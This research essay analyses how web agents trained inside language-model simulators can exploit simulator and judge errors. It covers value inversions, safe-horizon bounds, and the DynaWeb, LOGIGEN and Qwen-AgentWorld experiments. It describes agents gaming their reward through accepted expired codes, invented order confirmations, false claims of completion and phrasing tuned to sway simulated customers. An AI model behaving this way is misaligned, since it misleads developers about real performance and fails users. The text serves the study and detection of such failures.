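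Every value inversion has a counterpart in reward hacking, but not every case of reward hacking has a counterpart value inversion. The counterpart is constructed by comparing how often a good policy and a bad one that the model prefers take each action in each state of the real environment. A new reward is then defined to be positive for whatever the bad policy does more often and negative for whatever the good policy does more often. Under this reward, the bad policy also scores higher in the real environment. For the shopping agent, the new reward would be positive for entering expired codes. Nobody would write such a reward by accident, so the construction gives little reason to think that a defence against reward hacking would also stop model exploitation.

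The results differ again when the developer chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a coarse but safe proxy reward then always exists. In their example, a robot's owner values three clean rooms equally. A reward that covers only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's preferences. A reward that covers only the attic does reverse them, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

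*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no such guarantee for environment models and describes exploitation as persisting in finite sets of policies, but its counterexample doesn't support so strong a reading. The counterexample has three policies: one earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and one falls in between. Every possible environment model ranks them in that order. The example lacks a coarse but safe model only because no model can get the ranking wrong.

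The simulation lemma gives some reassurance when the list of policies is finite. If the real success rates of five saved policies are at least 10 points apart, and the model's estimate of each rate is off by less than 5 points, the estimates must rank all five correctly.

### The safe horizon

Since tiny inversions may not matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a graded version. Two environment models are *ε-exploitable* if they disagree about some pair of policies and each prefers its own choice by more than ε. For that to happen, the errors about the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. If the tight simulation lemma limits each error to ε or less, such an inversion is impossible. Solving for the horizon gives the longest one with this guarantee:

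H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

For ε = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Worst per-step error δ | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 |
| 0.0001 | 32.2 |
| 0.00001 | 100.6 |

Making the model ten times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about threefold. At the common discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee requires the model's worst error to be at most about 1 in 100,000.

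The requirement is this strict partly because of the choice of ε. A tolerance of 0.1 is a tenth of what the agent can earn in a single step, but only a thousandth of the highest possible return over 100 steps. A developer willing to accept inversions worth a tenth of the highest return could set ε to 10, and the required accuracy would fall to about 1 in 900. For a 20-step task with a single reward at the end, limiting the error to about 0.5% per step is enough to rule out inversions larger than 10 percentage points.

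Even these easier targets apply to the worst error over all states and actions, so a developer can't use an average accuracy score in the formula. Suppose one recorded rollout in 20 contains an expired code, each rollout has 20 steps, and the simulator has an error of 0.7 on the expired code but predicts everything else perfectly. Its average error is 0.7/400, or less than 0.2%. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a horizon of about 8 steps for that average, but only 1.1 for the worst error, 0.7. The average also depends on the policy. Once the agent has learned to enter an expired code in every rollout, the same simulator has an average error of 3.5%. Researchers usually measure this kind of average for web simulators.

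The worst error is a rough guide to how exploitable a model is. It treats all wrong predictions alike, so a simulator that always printed the wrong time at the bottom of the page would have the maximum error of 1, even if the time never affected a purchase. In the paper's small examples, with a discount factor of 0.9 and returns of at most 10, a model with a worst error of 0.81 had a largest inversion of 0.66, while one with a worst error of 0.64 had a largest inversion of 4.35. The model with the lower worst error was therefore more exploitable. The guaranteed ceilings for the two were nearly the same, at 8.79 and 8.52.

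Those examples vary only the probability of taking the first action, so a wider set of policies could contain larger inversions. The paper also proves that the ceiling is reached exactly in the worst case, using a model that swaps two actions. The action that is safe in the model can, in the real environment, remove the agent from the only state that gives reward.

### From a possible inversion to a failure in training

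An inversion can exist without training ever reaching it. In the example of sellers and reviews, the simulated return rises fastest if the agent compares more sellers and reads more reviews, which also raises the real return. The inversion does harm only when something forces the agent to trade one activity for the other. If a limit on page loads meant that the agent had to give up one unit of comparing to do two more units of reading, it would learn to make that trade and the real return would fall. Such limits matter more as the policy improves and runs out of changes that require no trade-off.

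Skalse and colleagues make the same reservation about their own theorem, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest that future work should weight inversions by how likely training is to encounter them. They worry more about simple behaviour that the proxy underrates than about complicated behaviour, which training is unlikely to find. An agent might learn the simple behaviour early, giving the developer reason to trust the proxy, and then abandon it as training continues. Route A in the headphones example, which the simulator slightly underrates, fits this description.

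*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, under which an optimised policy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than some baseline policy. If we apply this test to environment models and use the policy before training as the baseline, the policy in *WoVR* is not reward hacking, even without new recordings, because training improved it despite the model's optimistic errors. The Doom agents trained at low temperatures are reward hacking if the baseline is a random player, though they score only slightly below it.

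The inevitability theorem also assumes conditions that most agents don't meet. It requires a finite number of states and actions, and a policy that can set its action probabilities separately in every state. A neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states can't do that, so the set of policies it can represent may lack the volume that the theorem needs. Part of the argument still applies. If the gradients point in different directions at even one setting of the network's parameters, a small change to those parameters will produce an inversion. With many parameters, the directions would match everywhere only by coincidence.

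The theorem further assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the environment. A web agent doesn't, because a shop's server tracks things that no page displays, such as how many headphones are left or whether a code has been used. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves this case to future work. It notes that one can make such a problem fully observed by treating the agent's beliefs about what it can't see as the state, but those beliefs vary continuously, and the proof covers only finite settings.

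## What changes when the environment model is a language model simulating the web?

When a language model simulates a website, the agent, the simulator and usually the judge are all language models that take each other's text as input, and no part of the system runs the website's code.

### One training step

The agent that must buy headphones for at most 80 dollars usually receives each page as an *accessibility tree*, a text outline that browsers produce for screen readers. Each line gives an element's type, its label and sometimes its state, such as a link called "Cart (1)", an empty text box called "Discount code" or a disabled button called "Place order". The outline is much shorter than the page's source code, so a language model can read it at every step, but it covers only what the page displays.

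The agent reads the task, the tree and its own earlier steps. It writes some reasoning and then an action, such as clicking a link, typing into a box, scrolling, going back or stopping.

The simulator reads the current tree and the action, then writes the next tree. Most actions change only a small part of a page, so some simulators first describe the change in words ("the total falls from 95 to 76 dollars") and then edit the tree to match. The agent reads the new tree and acts again until it stops or reaches a step limit. The judge then reads the task and the finished rollout and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

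Finally, as in the first worked example, the training algorithm updates the policy by comparing each reward with the average, usually taken over several attempts at the same task. If two of eight rollouts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25, so those two score +0.75 and the other six score −0.25. *Clipping* limits how far a single update can change the probability of what the agent wrote. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) train web agents with a loop of this kind in *DynaWeb*.

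The update depends on the verdict, not on how the agent earned it. If one of two rewarded rollouts found a cheap seller and the other entered an expired code that the simulator accepted, both score +0.75.

### How a false page can earn a reward

The simplest exploitable error occurs when the simulator allows an action that the real site would refuse, as with the expired code. *SynthTools* (2025) gives the example of a flight-booking tool, which should reply "no seat available" when the requested cabin is full. If the simulator issues a ticket anyway, the agent learns that it doesn't need to look for another flight.

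Two papers document this kind of error. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated tool calls with the results of running the tools' code. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote "Workout scheduled successfully" for a call that fails when the code is run. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice inputs that have the right format but the wrong meaning, such as a company's name where a tool needs its stock ticker. Depending on the model, they caught only 63% to 71% of these mistakes.

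The choice of training data can make this worse. Liu and colleagues trained one small simulator only on calls that had changed something. When a call should have failed or changed nothing, the simulator's response never matched the correct one. It wrote success messages where the real tool would have returned an error or a brief acknowledgement. A web simulator trained mostly on recordings of successful shopping trips could make the same mistake.

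A simulator can also invent a confirmation. Suppose the agent fills in the delivery form and clicks "Continue". The real shop would show a summary page with a final "Place order" button, but the simulator writes "Thank you for your order". The agent stops, the judge accepts the confirmation, and the agent learns to stop without placing the order. Both kinds of error, by simulator and by judge, have been observed separately. When Liu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate an analysis of one stock, Toyota, it also made up a full set of results for Sony. The judge in *Gecko* passed one in eight failed attempts. The claim that these errors would teach a web agent to stop early is an inference from how training works.

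The agent can also be rewarded because the simulator forgets something. Suppose the agent adds a 30-dollar case to the cart by mistake and then adds the right headphones for 75 dollars. The real total is 105 dollars, but if the simulator leaves the case off the checkout page, the agent appears to have stayed within budget. The simulator in *DynaWeb* uses only the current page, the action and the task, so if the agent moves to a page that doesn't list the cart's contents, the simulator has to guess them later. Zhang and colleagues address this by having a language model keep a running record of the task's state. If the record reads "apples in cart: 3" and the agent removes one apple, the model changes the 3 to a 2.

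Liu and colleagues list lost state among the known failures of language-model simulators, but they supply the full state with every call, so their results don't show how much a simulator forgets over a long rollout. They do show that simulators often fail to record additions. When the models made a wrong prediction for a call that changed at least three things and created new records, they left out new records in 68% to 79% of cases. It is again an inference that a shopping agent could benefit from these omissions.

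The agent's wording might also influence the simulator. In a real shop, a note to the seller claiming that "support has approved the discount" doesn't change the price, because the checkout code never processes it. A language-model simulator receives the note as input along with the rest of the page and may write a lower total. The closest evidence comes from simulated customers, not web pages. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with a language model playing the user, at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0. The low-temperature user led to higher rewards earlier in training, and the rewards stayed higher, but the agent's actual competence declined. *LOGIGEN* infers that the agent had learned to phrase its questions in ways that reliably drew favourable replies. This resembles the Doom experiment, where a more random simulator made the agent's tricks less reliable.

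Simulated users also tend to be too helpful even before anyone trains against them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based environment models, describes a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. Many of the simulated users were excessively polite and forgiving, which made the tasks easier. The comparison did not cover websites, but if simulated websites have a similar bias, their errors will favour the agent more often than chance would suggest.

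### Which changes language models simulate badly

*EnvSimBench* contains 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a fund-management system and a login service. For each call, Liu and colleagues showed seven leading language models of early 2026 the call, the tool's code and the complete stored state, and asked them to predict the tool's response and every change to the stored state. They ran the code to get the correct answers.

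The models predicted the state correctly at least 97% of the time when a call should leave it unchanged, but only 10% to 23% of the time when a call should change it. The high score is less impressive than it looks, because a simulator that always predicted "no change" would get 100% on the calls that should change nothing.

A larger set has 100 calls for each number of changes. The table shows the range across the seven models and the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose written responses were often right when its predicted state was wrong.

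| Changes to the stored state | Correct state, all seven models | Correct state, Gemini | Correct response text, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 100% | 61% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 81% | 95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 39% | 90% |
| 3 | 0–30% | 30% | 96% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 5% | 87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 24% | 89% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 8% | 45% |

The number of changes is only part of the difficulty. Models can handle ten changes that follow one pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, but they do badly when each change needs its own reasoning. One call in the main set checks a one-time password and updates five different values. Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right response, but none predicted the right state. No model got the time of the check right, which was impossible without running the code, but four also failed to update the field that marks the verification as complete.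 Placing an online order is difficult to predict for the same reason, since it may empty the cart, reduce the stock, charge a card and create an order record.

Letting the models reason before answering made little difference, with scores of 19% to 25% on calls that change something. Specialised training helped with simple calls. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a balanced mix of examples, beat all seven larger models on calls with one to four changes, but got only 2% of calls with five changes right.

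A web simulator's error rate could be lower or higher than these figures. The test counts a prediction as wrong if a single value differs. On calls with three or more changes, between 23% and 28% of the failures involved a value that depends on when the code runs, such as a timestamp, and a shopping agent would rarely benefit from a wrong timestamp. But a web simulator usually has to work without the site's code or database, while the models in *EnvSimBench* could read both for the environments they simulated.

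Many errors also hinder the agent. In one case, four models rejected three valid wildlife sightings. Three of the models marked valid latitudes as invalid, and the fourth reported duplicates within a minute of each other, although the sightings were more than 11 days apart. Liu and colleagues count wrong states without separating those that would help an agent from those that would hinder it, and they don't train a policy in the simulators. Their results show that there are many errors an agent could find during training, but not how many would increase its reward.

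### Hallucination drift

When an agent explores situations missing from its simulator's training data, the simulator's responses move away from those of any real environment. Li, Wang and colleagues call this *hallucination drift*. They describe it as a recurring failure of training inside language-model simulators, and they consider it an open question how to keep a free-form simulator accurate while the agent explores.

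Drift is the language-model version of leaving the region that the data covers, as Schneider's cart controller did. It doesn't always lead to model exploitation, because a drifting simulator might produce dead links and meaningless error messages, which give the agent no reward.

Errors also accumulate within a rollout, which is a separate problem from drift. If the simulator writes a false page at step 3, it must build on that page at step 4, even if the agent is doing nothing unusual. Li, Wang and colleagues cite tests on computer-use tasks in which language models identified the correct next state more than 75% of the time but rarely exceeded 65% when they had to predict a whole procedure.

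### When the simulator and the judge are both wrong

A failed rollout can earn a reward if the judge misreads accurate pages, or if the pages are false and the judge reads them correctly. Improving the judge helps less in the second case, since false pages may contain no sign of an error.

Zhang and colleagues measured how a simulator affects a judge's verdicts. They used a tool-use benchmark's official checker to determine which of GPT-4o's attempts succeeded. They then had a language model judge the same attempts, once with responses from the real tools and once with simulated responses. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. It wrongly passed 12.5% of the failures in both cases.

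In this test, the simulator's errors made the agent miss some rewards it deserved but gave it no extra undeserved ones. However, GPT-4o had not trained against the simulator, which the researchers built for rehearsing tool calls before making them for real. The result is comparable to that of a test of the headphones simulator on the untrained agent, before training has made reward-raising errors common.

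Even error rates like these could distort training on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds in 10% of its rollouts, a judge with the error rates for simulated tools would correctly reward about 9% of all rollouts and wrongly reward about 11%. More than half of the rewards would then reinforce failed attempts.

The problem may be worse when the same model simulates the environment and judges the agent's success. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) use OpenAI's o4-mini to write the tools' responses and to decide whether the agent succeeded. If a model wrongly treats clicking "Continue" as completing an order, it may generate a false confirmation as the simulator and then accept it as the judge.

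Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator generates a false order confirmation in 10% of rollouts, even though the earlier pages show the agent never clicked "Place order". A separate judge that misses this evidence one time in eight would wrongly reward 1.25% of all rollouts. A judge that tends to make the same error as the simulator could wrongly reward nearly all 10%.

Using a different model as the judge should therefore help, but different models can make the same mistake. When Liu and colleagues had models simulate a tool for returning borrowed equipment, four of the models gave the item the same plausible status, which appeared nowhere in the tool's code.

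This overlap makes it harder to separate model exploitation from reward hacking. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the differences between simulation and reality into observation, action, transition and reward errors. For the shopping agent, an observation error might be a warning that appears on the real page but not in the accessibility tree. An action error might be a click that works in simulation but hits a pop-up on the real site. Accepting the expired code is a transition error, and passing a rollout in which the agent bought the wrong headphones is a reward error.

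One sentence from the agent can cause two of these errors at once. If it writes "The discount has been applied and the order is complete", the simulator may produce a matching page, and the judge may accept the claim without checking the page. Replaying the actions on the real site would expose the false page. A developer could then test whether the judge is also at fault by giving it the real pages with the agent's original text, much as Zhang and colleagues gave their judge the same attempts with real and simulated responses.

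### What makes exploitation easier or harder

A simulator that writes free-form text can be wrong in many ways. Li, Wang and colleagues note that natural-language descriptions do little to enforce consistency or completeness, and that structured formats are easier to check. An accessibility tree is structured, but a well-formed tree can still show a price that the shop never offered.

Language models also write convincing text about things they have no information on. In an example from Li, Inan and colleagues, an agent requests a customer's record that the simulator doesn't have. The simulator writes in its reasoning that the missing fields "can be filled with plausible data" and supplies details such as a street address and a date of birth. The resulting page looks as trustworthy as an accurate one. Li, Wang and colleagues report that a predicted page can also be very close to the real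 one but omit the one product the agent needs, so similarity to the real page isn't a safe guide either.

Finally, nothing forces the simulator to follow the site's rules. A real shop's software checks a discount code's expiry date every time, but a language model can sometimes generate a page that accepts an expired code. Developers can restore some of these checks by connecting the simulator to a database or to working code.

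A web agent starts as a pretrained language model that already behaves fairly sensibly. This gives it an advantage over the controllers in Doom, whose random search started with no knowledge of the game. Many training methods also penalise the agent for moving away from its original policy. The penalty is usually based on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which grows as the trained policy does more of what the original policy rarely did. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each route by exp(simulated success rate / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

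In the headphones example, the agent enters an expired code (route B) in 5% of rollouts at the start of training. If training can change only the agent's choice of route, the penalty has the following effect.

| Penalty weight β | Share of rollouts on route B | Simulated return | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.89 | 0.21 |

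A strong penalty nearly prevents the failure, but it would restrain the agent just as much if route B were a real improvement. Clipping alone is a weaker restraint because it limits each update, not how much the policy can change in total over many updates.

Ding and colleagues stop their rollouts after five steps because shorter rollouts leave less time for errors to accumulate. But the simulator can wrongly confirm an action or accept a code in a single step.

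Broad knowledge should also help the simulator. A language model has read about expired codes and sold-out flights, so it can often predict a refusal that is missing from its recordings of a particular site. But that knowledge describes typical websites, and relying on it can lead the model to ignore the facts of the case. In one *EnvSimBench* example, the stored state marked a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete it on the grounds that it was already complete.

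These restraints probably work best against behaviour that a sensible agent would rarely try, or that depends on a long series of false pages. They protect less against the simulator's errors in ordinary shopping, because a pretrained agent may well try a discount code without encouragement.

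## Have web agents been shown to exploit their simulators?

Language-model simulators make errors that web agents could exploit, but the evidence that agents do exploit them is indirect. In the most relevant experiment, Ding and colleagues found that agents trained only on simulated pages tended to do worse on working websites than an agent that had learned from recordings. Model exploitation would explain that result, but so would several simpler problems, and the paper doesn't report the measurement that could distinguish between these explanations.

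### What would count as evidence

In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 30% of simulated attempts and 25% of real ones before training, and training raises its simulated success to 70%. How to interpret that gain depends on its real success rate after training.

| Real success after training | Gap before and after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5 points, then 5 | The whole gain carries over |
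| 35% | 5 points, then 35 | Exploitation alongside real progress |
| 20% | 5 points, then 50 | Exploitation that makes the agent worse |

In the middle row, 10 of the 40 points gained in the simulator carry over to the real site, and the other 30 come from simulator errors that favour the trained agent. Someone who tested the agent only on the real site would see success rise from 25% to 35% and have no reason to suspect a problem. The last row shows a value inversion.

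The comparison needs the same tasks, starting pages and step limits in both places, preferably at several points during training. It also needs enough attempts to distinguish a real change in the gap from chance. With 200 attempts for each of the four success rates, the change in the gap would typically vary by about 6 points by chance, so a 30-point change would be convincing but a 5-point change would not.

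The gap between simulated and real success can clearly grow even when the agent isn't learning to exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose the real site shows a pop-up that ruins half of all otherwise successful attempts, and the simulator never shows it. If the agent's simulated success rose from 30% to 70%, its real success would rise from 15% to 35%. The gap would grow from 15 to 35 points because the agent completes more tasks, even though it hasn't learned to take advantage of the missing pop-up. Researchers therefore also need to read the rollouts and count particular errors. If the simulator wrongly accepts an expired code in 2% of rollouts before training and 40% afterwards, training has steered the agent towards that error.

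Simulated success depends on the judge as well as the simulator. The replay test described earlier can show which of them was wrong, if researchers score each rollout three times. With 100 rollouts, the scores might look like this:

| Pages | Who decides | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | The judge used in training | 70 |
| Real, from the replay | The judge used in training | 40 |
| Real, from the replay | A real checker | 30 |

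A *real checker* is a program that inspects the site's own records, for instance to see whether the shop's database contains an order for the right headphones. False pages cause the drop from 70 to 40, and the judge causes the further drop to 30.

A replay repeats the recorded actions however the real site responds. If the real shop rejects the discount code at step 6, the recorded click at step 7 may land on a disabled button, whereas a live agent could look for another seller. Replays therefore tend to understate what the policy can achieve. They help explain why particular rollouts earned a reward, but measuring the real return requires running the policy live.

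Both tests need a site that researchers can reset and that doesn't process real payments. Benchmarks with self-hosted websites meet this need. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks on five sites, including a shop, a forum and a map service.

### How DynaWeb trains its agent

Ding and colleagues built two simulators from GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One was for WebArena and the other for WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. They took their data from NNetNav, a collection of recorded web-browsing sessions, and removed sessions with missing pages or invalid actions. For each recorded step, they showed GPT-oss-120b the page before and after the action and had it explain and describe the change. They then trained the simulators to produce the same explanation and description from only the earlier page and the action.

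The policy was NNetNav's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had already been trained to imitate successful browsing. Its imagined rollouts began at pages drawn at random from the recordings, so some started partway through a task. The paper's text gives a limit of five steps, but its table of settings lists ten. The agent made eight attempts per task.

Ding and colleagues also replaced half of the imagined rollouts with expert demonstrations from the NNetNav data. Suppose four of a task's eight rollouts are demonstrations with a reward of 1, and one of the four imagined rollouts also earns a reward of 1. The average reward is then 0.625, so the five successes score +0.375 each and the three failures score −0.625 each. Four of the five reinforced rollouts are demonstrations. In the earlier example, where all eight rollouts were imagined and two succeeded, each success scored +0.75. The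 demonstrations therefore give the agent good behaviour to copy and also weaken the reinforcement of any imagined success, whether or not it deserved its reward.

Little else limited how far the policy could change. The training algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, clips each update according to how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce a whole rollout. But Ding and colleagues turned off the penalty for moving away from the original policy and made ten passes over the training tasks. They also trained the simulator beforehand and kept it fixed, whereas WebEvolver updates its simulator along with the agent. Any errors in the simulator therefore remained throughout training for the agent to find.

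### Results on working websites

The full method succeeded on 31.0% of WebArena tasks. The best baseline, WebRL, reached 26.7%, even though its agent had explored real web environments to collect training data. The table also shows results for the starting agent and for an agent trained with GPT-oss-120b as the simulator, without the extra simulator training.

| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
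| NNetNav, the starting agent | 15.8% | 28.5% |
| WebRL, the best baseline | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| Trained in an untrained simulator | 20.9% | 28.6% |
| Full method | 31.0% | 35.4% |

The WebVoyager column gives averages over the 13 sites for which Ding and colleagues report results. The full method's average is 35.4%. The paper also lists 38.7% for the full method in a column headed "All Rec", but this is apparently the score for the recipe site Allrecipes, not an overall score.

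The full method beat the starting agent on all five WebArena sites and on every live site except GitHub, where success fell from 14.1% to 11.2%. Ding and colleagues attribute the weak results there to quickly changing pages and tasks that need long plans.

Three further experiments suggest that errors in the simulator limited what the agent could learn. In the first, Ding and colleagues varied the length of the imagined rollouts, and the agent's success in the real environment peaked with rollouts of about four to five steps. They explain that shorter rollouts often ended before the agent could complete anything useful, while longer ones accumulated false content.

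The second experiment varied the share of real demonstrations. Agents trained only on simulated rollouts tended to finish below the supervised baseline. Those trained with about 40% real demonstrations did substantially better than that baseline, and adding more brought smaller gains.

In the third, Ding and colleagues replaced the trained simulator with the original GPT-oss-120b and changed nothing else. The resulting agent scored 10.1 points lower on WebArena and 6.8 lower on WebVoyager. On the live sites, it did no better than the agent they had started with.

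When an action changed only part of the page, the simulator's description matched the reference description 97% of the time. Actions that loaded a whole new page made up about 36% of the data, and their results were harder to predict. GPT-5 graded these full-page predictions on whether the simulator interpreted the action correctly, reasoned correctly about its effect, produced the right page and avoided invented content. The average grade was 3.4 out of 4, but about 12% of the predictions were completely wrong.

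If we count those 12% and every mismatch on the smaller changes, the simulator made an error on about 6% of steps. If errors are independent, more than a quarter of five-step rollouts and nearly half of ten-step rollouts would contain at least one. This helps explain why longer rollouts did worse. But like the average error rates discussed earlier, these figures don't show how often a trained agent would encounter an error or benefit from it.

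### Why these results don't settle the question

The strongest hint of exploitation is that training on simulated pages alone gave poor results. The supervised baseline appears to be the agent that training started from, so training seems to have lowered its real success. The updates were meant to raise its simulated success, and if they did so even slightly, the result was a value inversion.

But Ding and colleagues report success only in the real environment. Their appendices give the prompts and training settings but don't show how success in the simulator changed during training. The recorded training reward would not have been enough for a comparison, because simulated rollouts could start halfway through a task and stopped after a few steps, while the benchmarks require the agent to complete whole tasks.

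Prediction error without exploitation could have had the same effect on real success. If the false pages made the judge's verdicts close to random, training would reinforce arbitrary actions, and the agent could lose any sensible habits it had learned from demonstrations. Its real success would fall, but its simulated success would stay roughly flat because random verdicts give it nothing to exploit. A curve of simulated success over training could therefore distinguish this explanation from exploitation.

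The simulated pages may also have been too tidy. Ding and colleagues' prompt tells the simulator the agent's task and lets it shorten a long page by leaving out elements the agent is unlikely to need. An agent trained on such pages gets less practice at ignoring irrelevant links and could do worse on cluttered real pages. This would create a gap between simulated and real success even for an agent that never changed its behaviour. Short rollouts could do similar harm if the agent learned to expect every task to end within a few steps.

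The recovery with real demonstrations is equally hard to interpret. The demonstrations could have prevented exploitation by keeping the agent close to behaviour that works on real sites, or the agent could have improved mostly by imitating them, with the simulated rollouts contributing little. Two facts count against pure imitation. The starting agent had already learned from the same collection of demonstrations and still succeeded on only 15.8% of WebArena tasks. The agent that practised in the untrained simulator also fell well short of the full method, although both presumably received the same share of demonstrations. The quality of the simulated pages clearly mattered, but a poor simulator can hold an agent back through noise alone, without being exploited.

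To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run the same series of saved policies in the simulator and on WebArena, then replay the rollouts that succeeded only in the simulator. *WoVR* took the first of these steps for robots by plotting both success rates during training.

### Overfitting to a simulated customer

The closest direct evidence comes from agents that talk to simulated customers rather than use simulated websites. In the *LOGIGEN* experiment, the agent handled requests by calling tools that read and changed a database. The tools and database ran as real code, and only the customer was a language model.

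*LOGIGEN* removes much of the uncertainty about the judge by basing the training reward on how closely the database matches a target state. An agent can't earn this reward just by writing a persuasive account of its work, but it can still benefit from an unusually helpful simulated customer. For example, a customer might want a refundable ticket but be supposed to mention this only when asked. If a particular phrase reliably makes the customer volunteer the information, the agent can learn to use that phrase instead of learning which questions to ask.

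The researchers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters against DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, once at a low temperature and once at a high one. They then tested both agents on a separate benchmark, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The low-temperature agent kept its high scores throughout training when tested with DeepSeek, but its scores with GPT-4.1 rose and then declined. On the retail tasks, its GPT-4.1 scores peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply.

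The high-temperature agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the low-temperature agent. Only the low-temperature agent got worse as training continued, which would be hard to explain if GPT-4.1 were just a more difficult customer.

*LOGIGEN* therefore comes closer than DynaWeb to meeting the criteria for exploitation, because it tracks performance with both the simulator used in training and a different one, and the two diverge. The low-temperature agent learned something specific to DeepSeek, but the evidence is still incomplete. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, so the agent's success with real customers is unknown. The experiment also used only one agent model and one customer model in training.

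Simulated customers can also be too cooperative from the start, as the comparison with 451 people showed. One possible remedy is to train them on what people actually write. Li, Wang and colleagues describe how Naous and colleagues used 384,000 conversations between people and AI assistants to train a model to write the person's side. Customers trained this way may be less eager to help than an ordinary assistant playing a part, but that would not settle whether an agent could learn to exploit them.

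### Successful training inside simulators

Other experiments found that agents trained in simulators can match or beat agents trained in the real environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, describes simulators for seven kinds of environment, including websites, search engines and command-line terminals. The team built them from more than 10 million recorded interactions.

For the search experiment, the team created 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented but consistent facts. One database contained a 2029 ranking of smartphones with real brand names and non-existent models. The simulator acted as the search engine for these worlds, and the agent had to find the answers. Because the facts were invented, the agent couldn't answer from memory.

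The team then tested the agent on WideSearch, a benchmark that requires agents to collect information from the real web into a table. The main score, item-level F1, combines the share of the agent's table entries that are correct with the share of required entries it finds. Training in fictional worlds raised this score from 34.0% to 50.3%. An agent that started from the same model and trained with a live search engine reached 45.6%. This comparison covers only the first 60 training steps, so it doesn't show which method would score higher after longer training.

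The team deliberately made the simulator less helpful than a real search engine by instructing it to mix relevant results with less relevant ones and to withhold complete answers from the short previews. As a result, the agent trained in the simulator learned to open more pages, going from about 2.5 to 4 per task. The agent trained on live search went from about 2.5 to 1.5, because real previews often contained enough information. Both agents cut their searches from about 5 to 3.5 per task.

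This difference shows how readily an agent adapts to a simulator's peculiarities. The team had chosen one that encouraged thorough research, and the habit helped on the real web. The Doom controllers did well for a similar reason at a temperature of 1.15, where the simulated game was harder than the real one. An unplanned error that made search easier could have taught the agent to stop looking too soon.

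For the fictional worlds, the team obtained the correct answers by running database queries, so the answers didn't depend on what the simulator wrote during a rollout. The simulator also didn't have to reproduce the real web. In the team's accuracy tests, search was the hardest environment to simulate, and the best simulator scored only 37.8 out of 100. An agent can learn useful search habits from fictional pages if the pages are consistent with one another, but a shopping agent has to learn which codes and orders the shop will accept.

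### What happened without detailed instructions

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also reports a less successful experiment. The team trained agents to use software tools, first in a simulator without special instructions and then in one with detailed instructions about the environment's hidden state, the errors to introduce and the conditions for success. They tested the agents on real tools.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
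|---|---|---|
| None in the simulator | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulator without instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulator with instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

Without instructions, the agent got slightly worse on one benchmark and slightly better on the other. The team thinks the simulator had too little information to respond faithfully, which made the training signal too noisy. Exploitation could also produce this result, but the team doesn't report how often these agents succeeded in the simulator.

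The part of MCPMark closest to web browsing uses WebArena's sites. The success rate there went from 33.3% to 28.6% without instructions and to 38.1% with them. Those percentages fit 7, 6 and 8 successes out of 21 tasks, so each change is a difference of one task and is very weak evidence about web agents.

In another experiment, the team compared two simulators using 4,000 simulated environments for OpenClaw, an agent platform for everyday digital work such as scheduling and email. With the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-Plus as the simulator, the agent's score rose from 65.4 to 66.7 on one benchmark and fell from 47.9 to 47.8 on another. With the specially trained simulator, the scores reached 69.7 and 55.0. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that an untrained simulator was much less useful. However, the weaker simulator here mostly failed to help the agent rather than making it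 worse.

The Qwen Team considers whether its agents might have gained by exploiting quirks of the simulator, and concludes that its tests in real environments rule this out. Those tests show that some of the improvement was real, but they can't show how much of the simulated gain failed to carry over. An agent whose score rose from 30% to 70% in the simulator and from 25% to 35% in reality would pass the same test, despite extensive exploitation. The results are good evidence that simulated training can be worthwhile, but much weaker evidence that agents don't exploit the simulator's errors.

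### When inaccurate feedback helps

Li, Inan and colleagues compared training in simulated and real environments on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic examples, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks that required one application. They tested the agent on tasks that required two or three.

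| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| In the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| In the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

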